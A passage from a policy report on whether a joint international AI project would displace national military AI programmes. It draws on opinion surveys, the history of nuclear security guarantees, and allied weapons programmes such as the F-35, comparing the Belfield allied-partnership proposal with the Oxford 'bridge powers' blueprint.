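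They still saw uses for AI in national security. Some 73 per cent counted intelligence analysis among the most promising areas, and 78 per cent chose cybersecurity. Their biggest worry was misuse by adversaries, which 72 per cent placed among their top three threats. Officials with these views might welcome a joint project for its safety work while keeping a national programme for intelligence and cyber defence.

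The sample was small, and the Future of Life Institute, which paid for the survey, has proposed a single international facility for training frontier models. The results are also hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's attempt that year to remove a supplier's limits on military use. The institute's chief executive and a retired air force general complain in their foreword of a gap between what the experts think and what their institutions do.

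Recent surveys of serving officers are hard to find. *How do Americans feel about fully autonomous weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) found that active-duty troops opposed such weapons more strongly than the general public, but the survey was done long before soldiers could use AI models at work.

The position is similar for AI researchers, whose willingness to do military work could determine how easily a separate programme finds staff. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) asked them about lethal autonomous weapons, surveillance and logistics separately, which is useful because a researcher might refuse to work on a weapon but agree to improve an army's deliveries. That survey predates ChatGPT and the 2025 Pentagon contracts. Some researchers might prefer a civilian project to a defence programme, but there seems to be no good recent estimate of how many.

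### Support for cooperation and for staying ahead

No poll appears to have asked the same people about a civilian international AI project and a national military programme. The closest is Gallup's 2025 survey, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. In it, 42 per cent of Americans wanted their country to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 per cent with a smaller group of close allies, and 14 per cent alone. But 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries.

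If the same sample answered both questions, at least 40 per cent of Americans both favoured working with allies and wanted a lead, because the two shares, 61 and 79 per cent, add up to 140 per cent. They seem to want a bloc-level project that keeps America ahead. Gallup did not offer them the option of a project that included China.

The nine-country survey gives another reason to doubt that supporters of cooperation would oppose military AI. People with more confidence in international rules and cooperation were slightly more favourable to military AI, by about 0.10 points for each point of confidence. Jungherr and colleagues had expected the opposite. Part of the link may exist only because some people give high ratings to almost any statement. That habit could also help explain why people who saw more danger in AI were more favourable to its military uses. Or, as in the security dilemma,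 they may think AI is too dangerous to leave to their enemies.

### How much resistance a government would meet

A government that joined a civilian project but kept a separate programme for intelligence, logistics or planning would probably face little public resistance. Weapons that kill without human control would be harder to defend, particularly in Britain and Germany. Governments there might still win some support by describing the weapons as defensive, and the US government could point to a rival's programme.

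Voters may also accept a programme that stops short of deployment. ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026), from a Washington technology think tank, reports that 49 per cent of Americans supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them, and another 21 per cent favoured deployment. About 70 per cent would therefore accept the research, and research alone might alarm a rival.

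In the same poll, Americans thought, by 53 per cent to 29, that AI companies should be allowed to prohibit uses of their technology such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, rather than having to give the military full access. This result is more encouraging for a joint civilian project, because Americans might well support its peaceful-use clause on the same grounds.

Governments can ignore public opinion, however, especially on a subject that few voters follow closely. In the United States, 47 per cent of people thought that penalising Anthropic was government overreach and 29 per cent thought it necessary for national security, yet the Pentagon defended its designation of the company in court for months. The US government has also not joined the more than 100 countries that support a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, despite the 74 per cent in favour of a treaty. China's leaders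 do not have to win competitive elections. A US president who gave up military AI without good evidence that China had done the same might face more opposition than one who kept it.

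## Evidence on security guarantees as a substitute for national programmes

America's smaller allies, unlike the United States, can rely on a stronger country to defend them. If they trust its promise, they may be able to join a civilian AI project without also running their own defence programme. The best evidence comes from nuclear weapons, because the United States protected more than two dozen countries during the Cold War and many of them could have tried to build a bomb.

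Ryu (2025), in *Rethinking Nuclear Deterrence in a Shifting Global Order*, describes two fears that make security guarantees hard to rely on. The ally fears abandonment, in which its protector stays out when war comes, and the protector fears entrapment, in which a reckless ally drags it into a war.

The worked example's numbers roughly indicate how much the ally must trust its protector to go without a programme. Suppose the ally wants only to avoid falling behind. It would lose 6 if a rival led, and a programme that cancelled the lead would cost 4. If the ally thinks there is a probability *q* that its protector would offset the whole loss, its expected loss without a programme is 6(1 − *q*). It does better without a programme when *q* is above a third. If spillover from a civilian project cut the programme's cost to 2, *q* would have to be above two-thirds.

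### Promises, deployments and threats

A protector can back up a promise by stationing troops or nuclear weapons on the ally's soil. It can also threaten to withdraw its protection if the ally builds a bomb. Promises and deployments reduce the ally's need for a weapon, while the threat gives it more to lose by building one. Washington often used all of these measures with the same country, so it is easy to credit the promise with what the threat achieved. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Washington also pressed allies to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty and supplied or withheld civilian nuclear technology.

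*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many countries with a history of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. It concludes that guarantees make recipients significantly less inclined to seek nuclear weapons. *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work* (Narang, 2014) reports that this result held for exploring, pursuing and acquiring a weapon.

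Reiter (2014), in *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation*, tested the forms of protection separately. He found strong evidence that hosting foreign nuclear weapons reduces a country's motive for building its own, very limited evidence that alliances do, and no evidence that foreign troops do.

Fuhrmann and Todd Sechser reached nearly the opposite view when they studied attackers instead of allies. In a summary published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2014), they say they identified all 23 publicly known deployments of nuclear weapons abroad between 1945 and 2000. They concluded that alliance promises deter attacks but the presence of the weapons does not. Both results could be right, since a treaty might deter an enemy without reassuring the country it protects.

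Older studies conflict even on whether security guarantees raise or lower the risk of nuclear proliferation. According to Narang, two of them found that countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to acquire a bomb but not clearly less likely to pursue one. Others, including Fuhrmann's 2009 study of civilian nuclear aid, found that guarantees were associated with a higher risk. Selection bias may explain part of this, because countries in danger are more likely to want both a protector and a bomb.

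Narang tried to avoid the problem by comparing protected countries with each other. His data cover 64 countries under 67 defence pacts with nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 2001.

| Feature of the pact | Difference in the likelihood of pursuing a bomb | Difference in military spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Close military integration, such as a joint command or shared bases | 19.7% lower | About 13% lower |
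| Economic cooperation | 11.7% lower | About 10% lower |
| Precise conditions for when the promise applies | 12.6% lower, but not statistically significant | About 16% lower |

These are preliminary results from a draft paper with few control variables, and some weakened when he tested all three features together. Protectors may also integrate most closely with allies they already trust. The spending figures are still useful because military AI is more like ordinary defence spending than like a nuclear bomb. If the figures are roughly right, even a good guarantee leaves most of an ally's defence spending in place.

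The statistics also depend on how researchers classify countries. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, agrees with the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy that many datasets omit West Germany's interest in the bomb. A study that uses such data may count West Germany as a success for reassurance rather than a case of American pressure.

### West Germany and the case for coercion

West Germany's leaders were interested in getting their own nuclear weapons even though the country had about as strong a security guarantee as any has received. It had a defence treaty, the United States kept hundreds of thousands of troops and nuclear weapons on its soil, and West German forces had physical access to some of those weapons.

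Gerzhoy, in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the American guarantee to West Germany was not enough by itself. An ally in danger can never be sure what its protector's next government will do, so it has reason to want both the guarantee and a bomb. On his account of 1954 to 1969, the United States got West Germany to give up its nuclear ambitions by threatening to abandon it militarily and promising continued protection if it complied. The threat was effective because West Germany depended heavily on American forces.

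This would explain why, by Gerzhoy's count, 12 of America's 27 Cold War allies and clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons despite its protection. Lanoszka (2018) notes in *Atomic Assurance* that five of 14 NATO allies at least considered getting nuclear weapons by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Moscow's allies probably trusted their protector no more than America's allies did, but they had much less freedom to defy it.

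Miller finds the West German case convincing but thinks Gerzhoy doesn't make clear how much reassurance must accompany a threat. When President Johnson dropped the Multilateral Force, a plan for a jointly controlled NATO nuclear fleet, West Germany began to show interest in nuclear weapons again. American troops were still in the country, so its leaders seem to have wanted some say over the weapons in addition to the troops' presence.

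Lanoszka raises the more basic objection that threatening to abandon an ally could make matters worse if fear of abandonment is why it wants a bomb. He thinks a protector's best means of influence is its economic and technological power over the ally. This view fits the evidence on reactor fuel. It is also the more hopeful one for a civilian AI project, which could give its members something valuable to lose without putting their defence in doubt.

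### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, considered a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when American nuclear weapons were already in his country. The United States put heavy pressure on his government from 1974 to 1976 and got it to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Jimmy Carter then became president after promising in his campaign to withdraw American ground troops from South Korea. According to Lanoszka, a South Korean nuclear scientist suggested at a meeting in mid-1977 that the United States extend to his country the "nuclear umbrella policy" that Japan enjoyed. The American ambassador was baffled, because South Korea already had a treaty backed by American nuclear weapons. Lanoszka takes the episode to show that allies judge a guarantee largely by the troops on the ground, but Reiter's statistics do not support that view.

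Carter eventually abandoned the withdrawal, and South Korea did not build a bomb, though its violations of nuclear safeguards continued into the early 1980s. In 1991 the United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from South Korea, which responded by declaring that the peninsula should be free of them. This response counts against the view that stationed weapons are what keep an ally from building its own. Ryu attributes South Korea's restraint to the American troops who stayed and to Washington's frequent public promises.

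Taiwan also gave up its programme under American pressure. Lanoszka points out that both countries resumed suspicious nuclear work after the United States penalised them. He concludes that it is easier to keep an ally from becoming interested in a bomb than to end that interest later.

### Britain, France and Ukraine

Britain and France built nuclear weapons while under American protection. Narang attributes this to doubts about whether the United States would risk New York to save London or Paris. Britain is the weaker example, because it decided to build a bomb in 1947, two years before NATO existed. France belonged to NATO throughout the 1950s and still refused to give up the option of building nuclear weapons when it negotiated Euratom.

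According to Lanoszka, Britain needs American technological support to maintain its nuclear weapons, while France does not. A country can therefore have its own programme and still depend on its protector.

Ukraine received a much weaker promise. It inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union, though Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Under the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. None of them promised to fight for it, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" rather than "guarantees".

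Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. These events show what can happen to a country that gives up a weapon in return for a rival's promise to leave it alone. An AI agreement between rivals would have to rest on similar promises unless someone could enforce it. Ukraine's experience is little evidence of how well an alliance like NATO works, because Ukraine never had one.

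### Doubts about American protection since 2025

Dalton (2026) writes that many of the states most likely to seek nuclear weapons today are under the American nuclear umbrella. He includes Germany, Poland, Japan and South Korea among the countries with at least some public debate about seeking them. A decade or two ago, concern was mostly about countries such as Iran and North Korea.

Betts (2025), in *Nervous Allies and Trump*, blames both greater threats and reduced American reliability. Ryu thinks President Trump's doubts about the value of NATO might encourage countries such as Poland to seek their own nuclear deterrent.

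In January 2023, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, raised the possibility of his country building its own nuclear weapons. Chevreuil (2026) finds in *Friendly Proliferation* that a joint declaration with Washington that April calmed the debate but did not end it. Hersman (2026) reports in *The Future of Extended Deterrence with South Korea* that, at a summit in October 2025, the United States endorsed South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines and promised to support civilian uranium enrichment there. The United States is therefore now reassuring South Korea with technology that could also help it build a nuclear weapon sooner.

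Talking about building a nuclear weapon is still far from starting a programme to build one. An article in War on the Rocks warns that Poland, South Korea and others could lose American protection if they pursued nuclear weapons. But this threat is a weaker deterrent for allies that have less trust in that protection.

### What a guarantee would contain for AI

A nuclear guarantee mostly required a promise to retaliate, but a guarantee for AI would also require supplying things that armed forces use every day.

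| Part of the guarantee | What the ally would receive | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive systems | Tools to repair its networks, detect intrusions and stop drones | They become outdated unless the protector keeps updating them |
| Shared warning | Intelligence about attacks that a rival is preparing | The protector can stop sharing at any time |
| Reserved computing capacity | A fixed share of the protector's chips in a crisis | The protector may need the same chips |
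| Promise to respond | Help or retaliation after a serious AI-enabled attack | The attacker may hide its identity or keep the damage small |

No government appears to offer this whole package, though parts of it exist. NATO has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger its mutual defence clause, and since 2021 that a series of smaller attacks together might, but it decides case by case.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* comes closest to addressing the computing capacity part of a security guarantee. Allies that joined the American-led project it proposes would get access to advanced chips, which Belfield treats as a key reason to join. Chips could also give the protector leverage, as reactor fuel once did. Belfield notes that each of the dual-use goods controlled by nuclear suppliers has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while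 many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies.

This leverage would also worry an ally. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, during a war, after a quarrel between the two presidents. Ukraine had no formal guarantee, but other governments could see how quickly Washington could cut off such help.

A security guarantee against military AI would cover less than a nuclear guarantee. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas much of the harm from military AI would consist of stolen plans, disrupted services and slightly better targeting. In 2022 Albania, a NATO member, blamed Iran for a cyberattack that had shut down government services. It considered invoking NATO's mutual defence clause but instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran.

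Suppose a guarantee covers only half of the 6 that an ally would lose if its rival were ahead. If the ally believes its protector will honour the guarantee with probability *q*, its expected loss without a programme is 6 − 3*q*. When a programme costs 4, the ally will go without one only if *q* is above two-thirds, compared with one-third under a full guarantee. If a civilian project has cut the cost to 2, the ally builds a programme even when it trusts its protector completely, because it would still lose 3 without one.

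A threat to withdraw protection might also work less well for AI. West Germany would have been exposed to the Soviet Union for the years it needed to build a bomb, whereas an army can adapt an open-weight model in weeks. If Lanoszka is right that allies' interest in nuclear weapons is easier to prevent than to reverse, a similar guarantee for AI would come late, because most American allies with capable armed forces already use AI or are buying it.

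Britain, France and Germany have all sought AI that they can control, though all three belong to NATO. The alliance may have limited their ambitions, but it has not removed their demand for such AI. A guarantee might discourage expensive projects more than cheaper ones. For example, an ally with assured access to American frontier models might not train its own for military use, but still pay for drones and intelligence software.

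### Why guarantees do not reach the rivals

A guarantee can also displace military AI development from the ally to its protector. An American promise to defend Japan against AI-enabled attack would be worth little if America's military AI were much worse than China's. Japan might cancel a programme because of the promise, but the United States would then have a reason to expand its own, and the Chinese government could not easily tell whether the expansion was meant to protect Japan or to threaten China.

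In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, Monteiro and Debs (2014) argue that only very powerful states and weak states without firm guarantees have decided they need the bomb. Miller objects that this cannot explain West Germany's interest in the bomb. The very powerful states matter more for the AI race, because no one can offer the United States or China a guarantee. Belfield's plan reflects this difficulty, starting with a pilot project among allies and leaving agreements with adversaries until the last of its five phases.

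Rivals can only restrain each other, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to do this by threatening sabotage. To make this less dangerous, they suggest that rivals agree in advance how each side would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let each other see more of what happens inside them. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, so a government planning an AI project might reasonably doubt that its rival would carry out a threat of sabotage.

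The alternative is an agreement, and the United States and China took first steps towards one in 2026. After a summit in September, Washington announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. Such a channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, but it would not require either side to give up any military AI.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written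 statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024. After they met in Lima, both governments published summaries saying that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government was planning to hand that decision to a machine, so neither had to give up anything it wanted.

The commitment Bessent described would cover far more, including the choice of targets and the control of drones. Without a text, it is unclear whether "involved" means that a human approves each strike or only switches the system on. Inspectors would have trouble checking either, and both armed forces could comply while competing to build better software for the humans to use.

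## Programme and audit records of joint defence technology among allies

The United States and China have not agreed to give up any military AI, so some proposals start with allies. A joint project among allies can include the defence work that a peaceful-use clause would exclude. Allies have developed weapons together since the Second World War, and auditors have examined some of these programmes closely. If members of those programmes still wanted weapons of their own, a joint AI project would probably also leave some of its members' military demand unmet.

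### The Quebec Agreement and Britain's bomb

In August 1943 Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which brought British scientists into the American project to build an atomic bomb. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or sharing information with a third country. Churchill left it to the US president to decide what commercial benefit Britain would get from atomic energy after the war.

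The two leaders agreed in 1944 that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments chose to end it. But Roosevelt died in April 1945, and few members of Congress knew of either agreement when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act barred officials from sharing weapons information with any foreign country, including Britain. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes the wartime partnership as consisting largely of Britain and Canada giving research and some scientists to an American project.

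Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design. In November 1957 Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in the megaton range, and the following July Congress amended US law so that the two countries could exchange weapons designs again. The amendment reserved the most sensitive information for allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own weapons. Only Britain had done so, and its independent work therefore helped it regain access.

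The renewed partnership has lasted, and the two governments made their 1958 agreement permanent in 2024. But an ally deciding whether to put its best AI researchers into an American project might reasonably remember the twelve years between the original partnership and its renewal. Britain had relied on a president's promises, which Congress overrode without knowing they existed.

### Six later programmes

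| Programme | Who pays | Who holds the design and software secrets | Who can use it alone | Cost and schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter | The United States pays 81.9% of shared costs and Britain 4.6% | The US government and its contractors | Members choose their own missions but need American parts and updates | Estimated US acquisition cost up from $233 billion to $485 billion; main upgrade at least five years late |
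| Eurofighter | Britain, Germany, Italy and Spain | The four partners and their companies | Each partner, though all four must approve exports | British cost per aircraft up 75% by 2011 |
| British-Italian-Japanese fighter | The three partners | The partners, which have argued over how much to share | Each partner, if the design works as planned | Italy's development estimate up from €6 billion to €18.6 billion; due in 2035 |
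| Franco-German-Spanish fighter | The three partners | Disputed between the companies | Unsettled | First test flight postponed by years; due around 2040 |
| NATO surveillance aircraft | Participating allies, in agreed shares | Mostly the American manufacturer | No single member | Members cancelled the planned replacement in 2025 |
| AI work under AUKUS | Australia, Britain and the United States | Each country, with some exchange of models | Each country, for its own systems | No published total comparable to the others |

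The Eurofighter has the most equal partnership of the completed aircraft, and it shows that equality can be expensive. According to the National Audit Office's *Management of the Typhoon project*, Britain had cut its order from 232 aircraft to 160 by 2011, yet its forecast development and production costs had risen by 20 per cent to £20.2 billion. Each aircraft therefore cost 75 per cent more. The partners had different aims and made decisions slowly. However, the audit cannot show what a purely British fighter would have cost, and national weapons programmes often overrun too.

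Each Eurofighter partner can also stop the others from selling the aircraft. Germany held up a sale to Turkey until July 2025 because of Turkey's tensions with Greece, according to Bloomberg Government's *UK, Turkey Sign Eurofighter Deal After Germany Gives Nod* (2025). Britain and Turkey signed an £8 billion contract for 20 aircraft that October. An AI bloc with a similar rule could keep its models from spreading, but the rule might also prevent a member from helping a friendly country quickly.

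In 1985 France left the project that became the Eurofighter, because it wanted to lead the design and needed a lighter aircraft that could land on a carrier. It built the Rafale instead. Since 2017 France and Germany, later joined by Spain, have been trying to develop a fighter together, and some of the same disputes have recurred. The French company Dassault wants clear authority over the aircraft and has resisted sharing its existing know-how with Airbus, which represents Germany. The governments missed their own end-of-2025 deadline for settling the dispute. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, questioned whether Germany needed the same aircraft as France, which wants one that can carry nuclear weapons.

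Britain, Italy and Japan set up their rival programme on more equal terms. Their main companies each own a third of the joint venture that is designing the fighter, and the governments want each country to be able to modify its own aircraft. Even so, Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, complained in April 2025 that Britain was not sharing enough technology.

NATO's fleet of 14 large radar surveillance aircraft is the closest thing allies have to a jointly owned weapon. The fleet is registered in Luxembourg, operates from Germany and flies with multinational crews. It gives small countries access to aircraft they could not afford alone. But Britain and France also bought similar aircraft of their own, and in 2011 Germany withdrew its crew members from flights connected with the Libyan war, which it opposed. The other members filled the gap.

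The other partners were less able to replace the United States as a buyer. NATO had chosen six new Boeing aircraft to replace part of the fleet, but the United States pulled out in July 2025 and the remaining partners cancelled the purchase that November. A joint AI project that relied on American money or chips would have the same weakness.

AUKUS, a defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, is the only one of the six programmes that shares AI itself. In April 2023 the three countries tested a group of drones and ground vehicles in England. They exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight to recognise new targets. They later agreed to use common algorithms on their submarine-hunting aircraft to process data from one another's underwater sensors. In 2024 they relaxed export rules among themselves, but kept a list of technologies that still need a licence.

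The AUKUS trial suggests that close allies can share small models for particular jobs without merging their programmes. Each country kept its own systems, so nobody had to decide who would own a frontier model. That probably made sharing easier, but AUKUS therefore provides little evidence about how allies would govern a system none of them could build alone.

### The F-35 and the price of a shared system

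The F-35 is by far the largest of these programmes. Masiello (2026), the American general who runs it, told the Senate that governments had accepted more than 1,300 aircraft. He said the seven foreign partners offset about 20 per cent of what the United States would otherwise spend on research and development.

Partners have gained a lot from joining. The National Audit Office's *The UK's F-35 capability* (2025) finds the aircraft far better than anything Britain flew before. Britain committed $2 billion in 2001 and received 25 per cent of the votes on design and development. British companies make at least 15 per cent of every F-35 by value, although Britain is buying less than 5 per cent of the aircraft.

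Those votes did not give Britain the aircraft's source code, the human-readable program that engineers need to change its software. In November 2009 Jon Schreiber, a Pentagon official, said that none of the eight partners would receive it (The Aviationist, *F-35 JSF not an open source platform*, 2009). Britain had spent years asking for more control. The United States instead offered a laboratory in Florida where partners could prepare their own mission data, though Schreiber said nobody was completely happy with the arrangement.

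Mission data files tell an F-35 which radars and missiles it may meet and how to counter them. Suppose that an enemy introduces a new radar and a British F-35 detects its signal. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. After landing, the crew downloads the recording through a logistics network that the American-led programme runs.
2. Specialists at the laboratory in Florida add the new radar to Britain's mission data.
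3. They test the file on real aircraft equipment while simulators imitate enemy radars.
4. The Royal Air Force loads the finished file onto its aircraft, which can now recognise the radar.

Britain decides what to put in the file, but it cannot do all the work on it at home. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 PSC* lists 40 British, 20 Australian and 30 American staff at the laboratory that Britain and Australia share with Canada. Foreign customers pay the full cost of this support, yet US policy forbids them to test independently outside the continental United States, and American citizens must do some of the work. If the file needed a change in the aircraft's main software, Britain would have to ask the programme to make it.

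Britain's policy is to be able to use the F-35 whenever and wherever it chooses, which it calls "freedom of action". It has spent about £255 million on four facilities for this purpose, including its part of the Florida laboratory. A fifth, which will check that the aircraft are still hard to detect, will not open until the 2030s. Spare parts belong to the US government until a partner fits them to an aircraft. Britain also has to wait for the programme to integrate Meteor, its preferred air-to-air missile. It wanted this done by the end of 2024 and now expects the missile to be in full service in the early 2030s.

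Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the F-35 programme office had denied that the United States can disable the aircraft remotely. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* agrees there is no evidence of a kill switch, but argues that cutting off parts, networks and mission data would soon have a similar effect. In February 2026 the Dutch state secretary for defence, Gijs Tuinman, said that one could "jailbreak" an F-35 like an iPhone. The Aviationist's *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) disputes this, citing the aircraft's encryption and need for continuing support.

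The United States, with other partners' support, expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, and Turkey did not receive aircraft it had already paid for. Israel negotiated more independence. According to TWZ, it is the only customer that can run its F-35s outside the shared network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance itself.

The United States has reasons to refuse the same terms to everyone. More copies of the source code would give spies more places to steal it from, and separate national versions would be harder to maintain. Pooling saves money because many countries use the same system, but sovereign control requires each country to be able to change it.

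Abecassis and colleagues project a cost of $20.6 billion for an AI computing cluster in 2028. If five allies shared the cluster equally, each would pay about $4.1 billion. An ally that wanted complete independence would need its own cluster to train a replacement model, which would cost it five times as much. Fine-tuning a shared model would be far cheaper, but it would give a defence ministry something closer to control of mission data than to possession of the source code.

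Unlike Turkey, an ally expelled from an AI project could keep using any full model copy it already held. This should make sovereign control easier to provide, but it also gives the leading member a stronger reason to keep the best model on its own servers.

Sharing the F-35 programme among allies has not made the aircraft cheap or kept deliveries on time. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), by Congress's spending auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that all 110 aircraft Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days. According to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026), the share of time that American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in 2021 to 44 per cent in 2025. The programme has nearly 100 rules for dividing costs, and any exception needs the consent of every member it affects. However, most of the delays come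 from hardware, software and parts shortages that a national programme could also have had.

Britain, Italy and Japan all fly the F-35 and are also developing another fighter together. A bloc-level project that includes defence can therefore meet much of its members' demand for a capability without ending their demand for control. Some displacement, as the term is used for civilian projects, still occurs, but from a joint military programme to a smaller one.

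### Belfield's American-led partnership

Haydn Belfield models his proposed "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI" on the F-35. Its members would be the United States, leading AI and chip companies, and democratic allies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth. They would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a cluster in the United States and train a frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process on a larger scale every year or two.

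Private developers would join gradually. Belfield would still let them train frontier models, but chip makers would sell the newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership. Companies could buy older chips, build smaller models or develop products from the partnership's shared model. He thinks this could reduce the number of leading Western projects from about four to one.

Allies could use the model through a central service, or licensed organisations in each country could hold secure copies and fine-tune them. Inspectors would watch those organisations to prevent copying and some dangerous kinds of fine-tuning. The United States would probably make the final decisions after consulting its allies, and American agencies would run security. Allies could object or leave, and they would have some leverage because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan supply essential parts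 of the chip industry.

The partnership has no peaceful-use clause. Belfield expects its members to be "the first to gain economic and strategic advantage" from advanced AI, and he cites the F-35 as an example where the United States gets first access and the greatest defence benefit. An allied defence ministry would probably receive better AI than it could build, but on another government's terms. Those terms might limit allies to a weaker version of the AI. In March 2025, President Trump talked about selling allies a weaker version of America's next fighter, the F-47.

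Belfield puts the F-35's initial research and development cost at $400 billion and compares it with the cost of a very large AI cluster. That figure is close to the Pentagon's 2012 estimate, reported by GAO, of $396 billion to acquire the whole American fleet, of which only $55 billion was for development. The F-35 shows that allies have shared a large production programme, but it is weaker evidence that they would share hundreds of billions of dollars of development spending.

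He excludes China because of the risk of espionage and, unlike Goldstein and Salib, calls a joint project between the United States and China "neither feasible nor desirable". But he wants the partnership to reassure China. A government planning a surprise attack would struggle to persuade its allies and several companies to keep the secret. Members would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing power it would use, and they could share some of this with Beijing. Eventually the partnership could become the main place where foreign inspectors check frontier AI.

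### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues, from a group that included Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, propose a partnership without the United States or China. They address "bridge powers", countries with good researchers, data and computing facilities but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that these countries must choose between depending on American or Chinese systems and being weakened by avoiding them.

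Their case relies on countries pooling their researchers and resources. By the figures they cite, in October 2025 the United States had the computing power of about 1.08 million Nvidia H100 chips, China had 231,000 and the other G7 countries together had 79,000. But 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers came from or worked in countries other than the United States and China. Researchers would work together at a few central sites, and members would contribute money, chips, data or staff in return for licences. The partnership would invest in some unproven new methods instead of trying to match American spending.

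The blueprint promises members stronger military capabilities but does not say who would control military versions of the shared model, or whether one member could stop another from using it in a war. The partners in the Franco-German-Spanish fighter programme postponed similar questions. The blueprint also assumes that members can keep buying American chips, so at least at first they would depend on foreign hardware instead of foreign models.

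Unlike Belfield's proposal, the blueprint has no plan for reassuring China. The partnership it proposes is meant to give members influence over international rules and prevent the United States or China from setting them alone. Neither country would necessarily see the partnership as a threat, since it would start far behind both, but they would be more likely to if it caught up.

### Would an allied bloc sharpen the race with China?

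An allied project could make its members trust one another more while giving China a stronger reason to race. It would combine the members' money and talent, and probably their chip controls. China would face a single opponent with most of the world's AI computing power, and Belfield accepts that China might feel threatened.

Pooling also lowers what each ally pays for a military lead. In the worked example, a programme costs 4, so no state would build one alone for a lead worth 3. If two allies split the cost, each pays 2 and gains by building. A rival that has to pay the full 4 would do better not to match the programme if it expected to lose only 3 by staying behind. If it expected to lose 6, it would match the programme, and the allies' cost-sharing would have started a race.

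The wartime atomic bomb project is the closest historical case, since Britain and the United States shared their work and kept it from the Soviet Union, their ally. Moscow still learned much of it from spies such as Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who arrived with the British team. But Stalin had started his own programme before Roosevelt and Churchill met in Quebec, so their partnership did not cause the race. It may have deepened Soviet suspicion, though a purely American bomb would surely have done so too.

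China's stealth fighters raise the same difficulty. China has developed two since the F-35 programme began, but it would have had every reason to do so even if the United States had built the F-35 alone. Neither case can show how much an alliance adds to an existing rivalry.

Supporters of a single allied project can reply that it would leave fewer competitors. If four Western laboratories merged, they would no longer have to cut safety tests to beat one another. This argument works for Belfield's plan if the companies and allies give up their separate efforts. The record of allied fighter aircraft programmes is discouraging on that point.

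It works less well for the Oxford blueprint. If only the United States and China would otherwise stay at the frontier, a successful partnership of bridge powers would add a third contender. The partnership would reduce the number of contenders only if several of its members would have built frontier models separately, and the blueprint argues that hardly any could afford to.

A single project might also be easier to bargain with. In the 1981–83 talks on medium-range missiles, Soviet negotiators wanted to count British and French missiles alongside American ones, but the United States refused to negotiate over weapons it did not control. That dispute would not have arisen if all three countries had kept their missiles in one programme. Similarly, China would have less reason to agree to limit its frontier training if Britain, France or Japan could continue theirs outside the agreement.

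But allies inside a project can obstruct a bargain too. In 1958 Britain would accept a halt in the production of bomb material only if the United States supplied material for British weapons. Members of an AI bloc might demand similar compensation before accepting a limit, especially if they had joined to strengthen their own forces. Belfield's partnership would reduce this problem by leaving final decisions to Washington, but it would deny many allies the control they want.

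Timing may matter as much as membership. Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries until the partnership has completed its pilot, expanded and absorbed its competitors. By then its lead would be far longer, and China might see its offer much as Moscow saw the Baruch Plan in 1946. Offering some verification during the pilot would be easier for the members, since they would have fewer secrets to protect, and would let China judge, before the lead grew, whether the partnership kept its promises.
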